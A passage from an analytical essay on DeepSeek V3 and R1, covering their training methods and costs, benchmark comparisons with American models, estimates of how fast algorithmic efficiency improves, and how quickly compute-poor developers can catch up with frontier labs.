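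*Multi-token prediction* helps a model learn more from the same text. V3 learned to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, using a small extra module that users can discard after training. DeepSeek compared pairs of trial models trained on the same text, one with the module and one without. In the larger pair, the module raised the score on programming problems from 44.5 to 53.7 per cent and on school mathematics from 72.3 to 74.0. The general knowledge score fell by about a point. The error in predicting ordinary text fell only from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte. Scaling laws predict this error, so a researcher who tracked nothing else would have missed the gain.

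### R1-Zero and checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been through pretraining. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training on worked solutions, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model needs to learn. The model practised on checkable problems, which were mathematics with a definite answer, programming tasks with test cases, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to mark automatically. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the content of its reasoning was not scored.

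The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to a question with one another. The model writes 16 answers, the software marks them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO limits the credit it gives for making any one answer much more likely, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a recent copy of itself.

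An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. GRPO doesn't necessarily produce a better model, since PPO did almost as well on a small DeepSeek model after careful tuning.

The formula also helps explain why this stage was cheap. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would get at least one right answer in a group of 16 only about 1.6 per cent of the time. R1-Zero, which was trained from V3-Base, started at 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. That is an average of two or three right answers in 16. By the end of training, its score was 77.9 per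 cent. DeepSeek had already paid for most of this ability in pretraining, on text that included a lot of mathematics and code.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in all. It took 512 H800 GPUs about 198 hours, a little over a minute of GPU time per answer. The answers grew longer as training went on, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

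In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, Amodei considers V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting because it essentially replicated o1. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which links to the essay, asked whether he was underplaying R1-Zero, and quoted the ARC-AGI benchmark team's view that it was "significantly more important than R1". Amodei is probably right about the engineering. But R1-Zero matters more for who else can build reasoning models, because it learned to reason without human-written solutions, which a small company might struggle to collect.

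### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style, had a language model imitate the rewrites, and trained V3-Base on a few thousand of the results. After a round of GRPO, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers that the partly trained model had written, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning.

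That last stage also rewarded helpfulness, which no simple rule can check, so a second model scored it. DeepSeek used this reward only for the final 400 steps, because with more training the second model's scores kept rising while R1's programming got worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that extending reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable way to score answers is an open problem. They also used little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests take too long to run.

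### How good the models were

DeepSeek's two papers give these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
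| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 roughly matched the best American models that did not use long reasoning. It was clearly ahead of them in mathematics but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science and software. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and bug fixing but trailed it in science and was far behind on factual questions. DeepSeek tested the other models itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small gaps between R1 and o1 mean little.

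The AIME result may also be inflated. V3's training text runs to July 2024, after the 2024 contest took place, so it could include the questions. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't catch paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff is a better test. R1 scored 78.8 per cent on it and V3 scored 43.2, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to be real.

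### The two sums, and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours it measured by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 GPU-hour. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost $11.2 million.

The estimate of V3's pretraining compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assumes six operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

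We can check one sum against the other by dividing the operations by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip. An H800 is rated at about 10^15 with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so V3's chips ran at between a sixth and a third of their rated speed. That is believable for a large run, and it makes it unlikely that DeepSeek trained on several times more text than it reported in the same hours. DeepSeek could still have understated both the text and the hours. Amodei takes the $6 million at face value but notes that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens.

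*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released five months earlier. Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, about 11 times V3's total, to train a model that was about as good or worse. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million.

Most of the gap between Llama and V3 seems to come from V3's mixture of experts. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. If Meta trained on about as much text as DeepSeek, Llama took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two companies got nearly the same number of operations out of each GPU-hour. On that assumption, 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe mainly let DeepSeek's slower H800s match Meta's H100s, and V3 was cheaper because it did less arithmetic per token.

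The 11-fold figure is a poor estimate of what a mixture of experts generally saves. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the models compared also differed in their chips and several other methods. They prefer an estimate of about sevenfold, from an experiment in which Google researchers matched the operations per token of a dense and a sparse model. An early DeepSeek mixture of experts needed 40 per cent of the compute of a comparable dense Llama model, only a 2.5-fold saving.

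### What the $5.576 million leaves out

The $5.6 million figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek had no serious failures during that run and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so there were no restarts to add to the cost. The figure excludes the earlier research needed to find out which methods worked.

DeepSeek's V3 paper describes about a dozen trial runs to test 8-bit training, multi-token prediction and the new routing method. These runs account for part of the compute that the $5.6 million figure leaves out. At six operations per active parameter per training token, they took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of V3's pretraining. This is a minimum, because companies don't usually publish every experiment, especially the failed ones. It also excludes DeepSeek's previous model, V2, on which the company developed its versions of mixture of experts and latent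 attention.

For V3's final training stage, DeepSeek used some answers from an early internal version of R1 and from specialist models it had built to generate examples. The 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek counted for that stage are probably too few to include training those models. The $5.6 million figure also leaves out any compute that other companies spent on models whose answers ended up in DeepSeek's training text. Guo and colleagues found many such answers from OpenAI's models on web pages.

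Labor was another cost. The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others, and DeepSeek also paid annotators to rewrite and check examples.

Finally, the calculation treats the chips as rented, although DeepSeek used its own cluster. Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's whole stock of chips implies a price of about $20,000 each, so the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million, seven times the $5.6 million figure, not counting the servers, network and building. Two months' rent is a fair price for one run, since DeepSeek could use the chips for other work afterwards, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to pay to start.

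Later in 2025, in a revised version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported the computing time for R1's second stage: 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At the same $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000, about 5 per cent of V3's cost. Together the two stages cost $5.87 million. People who said R1 cost under $6 million were quoting V3's figure, but the sum is also under $6 million. The $294,000 also leaves out preliminary experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a model of 30 billion parameters.

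### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's papers mention only the chips it used for particular jobs: 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1 and an unspecified number of A100s. The most widely quoted estimate for the whole company, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, is about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei repeats this estimate but says that nobody can be certain it is true. He had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in a footnote to his essay because the reported total mixes all three chips and the H20 is less suited to training.

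Amodei guesses that a fleet of that size cost about $1 billion and was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He has an interest in a high estimate, since he runs a competing company and argues for export controls, and a well-equipped DeepSeek makes it easier for him to say that the controls had not failed. But his main point holds even if the fleet was much smaller. DeepSeek could have done all of V3's official training in about 56 hours with 50,000 chips, or in under 12 days with 10,000. Either way, that training used a small part of what its chips could do in a year. DeepSeek could use the rest of the time to run experiments, train models it never released, and serve customers.

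### Comparing like with like

Much of the surprise at DeepSeek's figure came from comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei disputes the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model in training it.

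| Item | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, final training | 2.788 million H800-hours | $5.6 million at $2 an hour |
| R1, second stage | 147,000 H800-hours | $0.3 million at $2 an hour |
| Llama 3.1 405B, training | 30.84 million H100-hours | about $62 million at $2 an hour |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, training | not published | "a few $10M's", according to Amodei |
| DeepSeek's reported chips | about 50,000 Hopper GPUs | about $1 billion to buy |

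The first four rows are roughly comparable with one another. The last row covers equipment that DeepSeek would use for years, so it is better compared with other companies' hardware budgets.

If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a quarter and a ninth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The range is loose because Amodei gives no exact number and doesn't say what his figure includes. He says that Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and that Sonnet was still notably ahead. In DeepSeek's own table, Sonnet fixed 50.8 per cent of the bugs in a software engineering test and V3 fixed 42.0, though V3 did much better in mathematics. Amodei concludes that the saving was no more than the usual yearly fall in costs would produce.

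Sonnet is also a tougher comparison for DeepSeek than Llama is. It beat Llama by 14 points on graduate-level science and by 26 on fixing software bugs, and it may have cost less to train. DeepSeek's advantage over an efficient American developer was therefore probably well below the 11-fold gap with Meta.

### What the runs show about scale and followers

V3 and R1 barely test the claim that more compute produces better models, because both only matched levels that American models had already reached. V3 outperformed Llama, but that doesn't refute the claim either, because scaling laws apply to models trained with the same methods, and Meta's were different. DeepSeek's own models kept improving with more compute. V3 was larger than V2, was trained on more text and scored much higher, though DeepSeek had also improved the design and the data. R1-Zero was still improving late in its training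 run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers and its performance jumped.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the most valuable efficiency gains depend on already having a lot of compute. They trained small models of up to about 165 million parameters with and without various improvements. Three methods that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Methods they expected to need a lot of compute gave little benefit or made the small models worse. They put mixture of experts in this second group based on the literature. Josephson, a co-author, concludes that developers with the most compute have a research advantage because they can see gains that don't appear in small experiments.

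This evidence applies less well to DeepSeek's methods, because the experiments did not include a mixture of experts. Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI progress, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and DeepSeek's trials partly support him. Multi-token prediction raised the programming score of a 16-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 26.8 per cent, in a run that used less than 1 per cent of V3's compute. Josephson answers that most independent researchers cannot run what leading companies now call a small experiment, which uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. DeepSeek could run experiments of that size, so its success is consistent with both views.

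Whether DeepSeek is a counterexample to the follower claim, that actors with much less compute can't get close to the frontier soon after it moves, depends on how much compute it had. Its final training runs used little, but if it owned anything like 50,000 chips, it did not have much less compute than the leaders. In that case, V3 shows that a well-equipped company outside the West could get close to the frontier, but it is little evidence about whether poorly equipped ones could.

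What DeepSeek made possible for others is better evidence against the follower claim. Anyone could download V3-Base and read how R1 was made. Another group would have needed 512 H800s for less than two weeks to repeat the second stage, or about $300,000 of rented time, plus suitable problems and engineers who could make the method work. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1 to train six smaller models, built on open models from Alibaba and Meta, and they became much better at reasoning. Training a model on a stronger one's outputs is called *distillation*, and it needs far less compute than pretraining. So by early 2025 a group with a few hundred chips could build a good reasoning model, provided that a richer developer had released the base model.

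Amodei accepted that several companies could produce such models at the time, but he expected this to end quickly as spending on reinforcement learning grew. He wrote that companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. R1's second stage, reinforcement learning, used about an eighteenth of the compute of V3's pretraining, so even DeepSeek could have used far more.

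## What cheaper training does for leaders and for followers

When training gets cheaper, a follower can reach a level that only the richest developers could afford a year earlier. The richest developers can use the same methods to go further on the same budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzed both effects more than a year before R1. Heim also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so at least one prominent supporter of governing compute already expected capabilities to spread to developers with much less compute.

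### One curve and two effects

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer starts with an investment, i, in dollars. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting test text, rather than what the model can do for its users.

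Over time, a dollar buys more operations and each operation contributes more to performance. A developer who spends the same amount next year as this year therefore gets a better model, which is the *performance effect*. A developer who only wants this year's performance can get it next year for less money, which is the *access effect*.

In Amodei's illustration of scaling, a model trained for $1 million solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, one trained for $10 million solves 40 per cent, and one trained for $100 million solves 60 per cent. If training became ten times more efficient, a developer with $10 million would reach 60 per cent, and one with $100 million would reach 80 per cent, assuming the pattern continued. The developer with less money would match the other's old model but still be 20 points behind its new one.

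Training costs can fall very quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Better algorithms contributed far more to this fall than better chips did. Algorithms halved the operations needed about every nine months, a factor of 40 over the period, while operations per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of four. Together, these gains account for most of the fall.

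The paper describes how one ability, "Capability X", spreads among three kinds of developer. A company that spends heavily to advance the frontier gets X first. A firm with a moderate budget gets it after another round of efficiency gains, and individuals or academic groups get it after several more. By then the large spender has moved well beyond X. If X is dangerous, the large spender has had some time to prepare defences, although Pilz and colleagues doubt this would be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

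This account implies that someone would eventually spend a few million dollars to match models that had cost tens of millions, but it doesn't predict who would do it or how soon.

### Conditions that change the gap

In the simplest version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and developers can use only the AI models they train. They then drop these assumptions and also consider what happens when performance reaches a ceiling.

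Once performance nears a ceiling, cheaper training does little for the leaders, but everyone else can still use it to catch up. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. The ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device reliably understands its fixed list of commands and a better model would add nothing. Even then, an early leader may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. R1 and o1 each fixed only about half the bugs in a standard software test, so the leaders still had plenty to gain on hard tasks. In routine uses, performance may reach a ceiling much sooner.

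Access to new methods is also unequal. Leading companies can hire more of the best researchers, and some design their own chips. They had also become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected methods to spread mostly through leaks, independent rediscovery and people changing jobs, but did not discuss a follower that finds efficient methods and publishes them, as DeepSeek did. Publication helps other followers, but the leaders can use the methods too.

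A developer can also give followers a shortcut by releasing a model's weights, but the followers then depend on a developer with a larger budget to release the next model.

Growing budgets favour the leaders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders' models improve as if their compute had grown fifteenfold. A follower with a fixed amount of compute gets only the threefold gain and falls further behind.

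### Estimates of how fast training gets cheaper

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of test text. They started from a scaling law and multiplied its two inputs, the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A newer model therefore counts as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really had.

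Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth of those two factors gives the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to threefold. Extra compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did over the period. The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. A later review by Epoch AI, whose author worked on some of the estimates, reports an argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this assumption.

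Amodei says his team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year, and he guesses that the rate had risen to about fourfold by January 2025. His fourfold figure seems to include better hardware. If operations per dollar double every two years, hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 a year. That leaves about 2.8 for everything else, which is close to what Ho and colleagues measured.

Neither figure directly measures how quickly followers catch up. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. In December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured it for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher, its author, also co-wrote MIRI's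 halt plan.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better.

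Critics pointed out that the individual slopes ran from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unstable. One critic thought Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 distorted the results because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the critic conceded that the two models did not explain most of the result.

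The general worry is still reasonable. Extrapolating from only Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, released five months apart, would give a 300-fold annual fall in training compute, although much of the difference came from Meta's choice of a dense model.

Critics also noted that developers have increasingly tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index. Later models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but moves some of the cost from training to use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose training compute, so many leading models are missing. Scher accepts that the method has serious weaknesses. His overall estimate is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. When asked to forecast the following year on the same index, one critic expected a fall of about 13-fold, so the two disagreed mainly about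 how far to trust the method.

Other estimates are both higher and lower than his. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The Epoch AI review also gives about 10 once post-training is included. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead estimates how quickly AI systems could do more research on a fixed stock of chips. That depends mainly on the compute needed to run a model, and he pools one estimate of this with three for training to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold.

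| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given error on text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Amodei | A guess for training costs, apparently including hardware | about 4-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability score, direct method | about 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| MIRI | Training compute for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold; author's own estimate 20 (2 to 200) |
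| Epoch AI | A best guess for all training, including post-training | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate, mainly for the compute needed to run models | about 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

Rates of 10 to 20 are more relevant than 3 to how soon a follower can match a leader's benchmark scores, because followers use distillation and post-training. But the follower's model will probably take longer to become as useful in practice than those rates suggest.

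### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei used his fourfold rate to argue that V3's low cost was unremarkable. He expected a model of the same quality as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to cost three to four times less to train about a year later. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than those models on the scaling curve, meaning that an American developer could have matched it with half the compute. Multiplying four by two gives eight, so V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as the American models. He called it "on-trend at best and probably not even that". The difference, he wrote, was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

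If V3 cost an eighth as much to train as Sonnet, Sonnet cost about $45 million, near the top of what Amodei's "a few" tens of millions could mean. The eightfold figure allows for a full year of falling costs, which looks generous because Amodei puts Sonnet's training only seven to ten months before V3's. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Allowing for its lower quality, V3 should then have cost 4.5 to 6 times less than Sonnet. That puts V3 on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more, and behind it if Sonnet cost less.

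If the catch-up rate were 20 instead of 4, V3 should have cost 11 to 24 times less than Sonnet, and no plausible reading of "a few" tens of millions gives a gap that large. Amodei's broad point therefore holds despite his imprecise dates, although his factor of two for quality is also a guess. V3's cost mainly surprised people who had not been following how quickly costs were falling.

### From a compute gap to a lag

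The rate of catch-up progress can be turned into a rough estimate of how long a follower stays behind. The calculation is simple arithmetic and does not come from Pilz and colleagues. Suppose a leader reaches some level with an amount of compute C, and a follower can use only C/G, where G is the compute gap. If the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is C/r^t. The follower can afford it once r^t = G, so

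t = ln G / ln r

For a tenfold gap and a rate of 4, the lag is 2.303 / 1.386 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. At a rate of 20, it is about 9 months. The table gives the lag in months for other values.

| Compute gap | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 25 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 100-fold | 50 | 40 | 24 | 18 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even very large compute gaps lead to moderate lags. A hundredfold gap produces only twice the lag of a tenfold gap. This weakens plans that rely on a large compute advantage to keep others from gaining a capability for many years. But nine months could be a long time in a race, and the leader keeps improving throughout.

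The formula holds the follower's compute fixed. If that compute also grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap at r = 4 closes in about 9 months instead of 20, because the follower gains from both more compute and cheaper training. The formula also leaves out the months a large training run takes and the time the follower needs to work out which methods to use, which may be longer if it has little compute for experiments. Finally, the formula treats r as constant, but r seems to be higher for some capabilities than for others.

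Open weights can eliminate the lag for anyone willing to use someone else's model, and a new technique can shorten it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. With a tenfold gap, the formula gives the four months between o1 and R1 only if r is 1,000, which is not believable as a yearly rate. The gap in total compute hardly mattered because the reinforcement learning stage still used so little compute, so R1 is a poor guide to the usual lag. There are now better measurements of how far Chinese models have trailed since then.

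### Whether efficiency helps the compute-poor more

If everyone's training becomes five times more efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Followers gain on the leaders only if they benefit more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this question for "compute-poor" companies, those with about a tenth of the compute of frontier companies. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

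A company short of compute has a reason to look for better methods, and it risks less by trying an untested design because its runs are small. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that richer companies probably have the advantage in inventing methods.

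Some methods also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times more efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains the paper finds at 2023 levels of compute. If this pattern is general, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from running a few good designs at larger scales, which smaller developers cannot do. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates them to 10^23. Better training data has probably also been a major source of progress, and its benefits may not depend on scale in the same way.

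Barnett, Scher's co-author on the halt plan, found evidence that small developers can invent a great deal. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and adds up the floating-point operations (FLOP) used for the experiments in the original papers. The researchers who introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs. V3's pretraining took about 80,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which researchers could test without training a full model.

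Barnett then finds that researchers could have made about half of the improvements with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research. Researchers could also keep improving their methods under a treaty that capped compute.

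The compute requirements are rising, however. Among improvements that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the capacity of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. This growth outpaced the fall in the price of compute, so researchers were spending more. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could easily supply that many, but most universities could not.

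His totals also understate how much compute the research used. Barnett counts only the experiments published when a method was introduced, so he leaves out failed attempts and later work to check that the method holds up at scale. The omission can be large. The trial runs in DeepSeek's V3 paper took at least 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15,000 times the total for the Transformer paper, and many of them tested methods that other researchers had already proposed in some form. So a small group can often invent a method, but proving that it works in a frontier model still takes far more compute. The study also excludes closed companies and post-training methods.

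DeepSeek relied heavily on methods that originated elsewhere. It developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for V3, and he thinks this overstates its share because companies tend to cite their own work.

Epoch AI also considers a second route, in which a follower copies methods instead of inventing them. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But copying still takes time, and leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and they would not need to if they could simply copy what worked.

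Distillation is the strongest example of a training method that favours companies with little compute, because it needs a stronger model to learn from and so mostly helps the company that is behind. It also takes little data, since about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough to distil it into a smaller model, compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, and by much more on narrow tests such as mathematics.

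Distillation helps followers less when their model is much smaller than the original. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8. The 7-billion version scored 55.5 and the 1.5-billion version 28.9. On graduate-level science, the smallest scored 33.8 per cent, less than half of R1's 71.5. Companies can also prevent followers from distilling their best models by keeping them private, and Epoch AI thinks followers still have to do much of their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

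Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. A fourfold saving would effectively reduce the gap to 2.5-fold and cut the lag at r = 4 from 20 months to 8. The same saving should not also be applied to Scher's rate of 20, which already reflects much of the benefit because he includes distilled models.

### Why efficiency can raise spending

Amodei argues that cheaper training raises demand for chips, while investors who sold Nvidia shares expected the opposite. Better models are so valuable that when an improvement halves the cost of reaching a given level of capability, developers keep their budgets and train a smarter model. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods within their own multibillion-dollar plans.

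An essay that Epoch AI published a few weeks after R1 makes the case in more detail. The performance effect makes large training runs more attractive. So does the *substitution effect*, in which customers use cheaper or better AI services in place of other things, such as human labour, and may end up spending more on AI in total. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3, including latent attention and its method for balancing the experts, should work at very large scale, so they help the biggest spenders too. Distillation, by contrast, mostly gives others access to capabilities that already exist.

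Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The Epoch essay agrees with his conclusion but not with the analogy. Economists mostly find that energy efficiency now lowers total energy use, and more efficient cars have not led people to spend more on fuel. Whether total spending on a good rises when it gets cheaper depends on how readily buyers replace other goods with it. Spending on AI will rise if lower prices lead businesses to move a larger share of their budgets to it, and fall if they just pay less for what they would have bought anyway.

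The cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As computing became cheaper, US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one. In AI, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, so efficiency does not always reduce spending. But efficiency didn't necessarily cause the increase, since investors may have been excited about AI for other reasons.

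The essay's argument depends on better models continuing to open up new uses. If AI stalled at about the level of early-2025 chatbots, nearly everyone would soon have one, and further efficiency gains would reduce total compute use. If AI widely replaced human labour, spending on compute could rise enormously. Wages and other pay make up about 60 per cent of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 per cent, so if businesses spent as much on compute as they do on labour, spending on compute would rise a hundredfold. This forecast concerns AI that did not exist, and the essay acknowledges that it may not arrive soon.

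Developments since R1 have so far supported the essay's argument. By April 2026, Epoch AI was describing an American data-centre programme larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, with single sites that would cost tens of billions of dollars. More efficient training had not led the leaders to settle for less compute. If demand for better models levels off, the leaders will have less reason to outspend everyone else, and followers will catch up even if their own budgets stay the same.

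## How far Chinese models have trailed the frontier since R1

Since R1, several groups have measured directly how far Chinese models trail the frontier, and most of their results lie between three and ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method. These measurements test the follower claim better than a prediction from the gap in compute, which would require a catch-up rate that nobody knows well.

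### Months between equal scores

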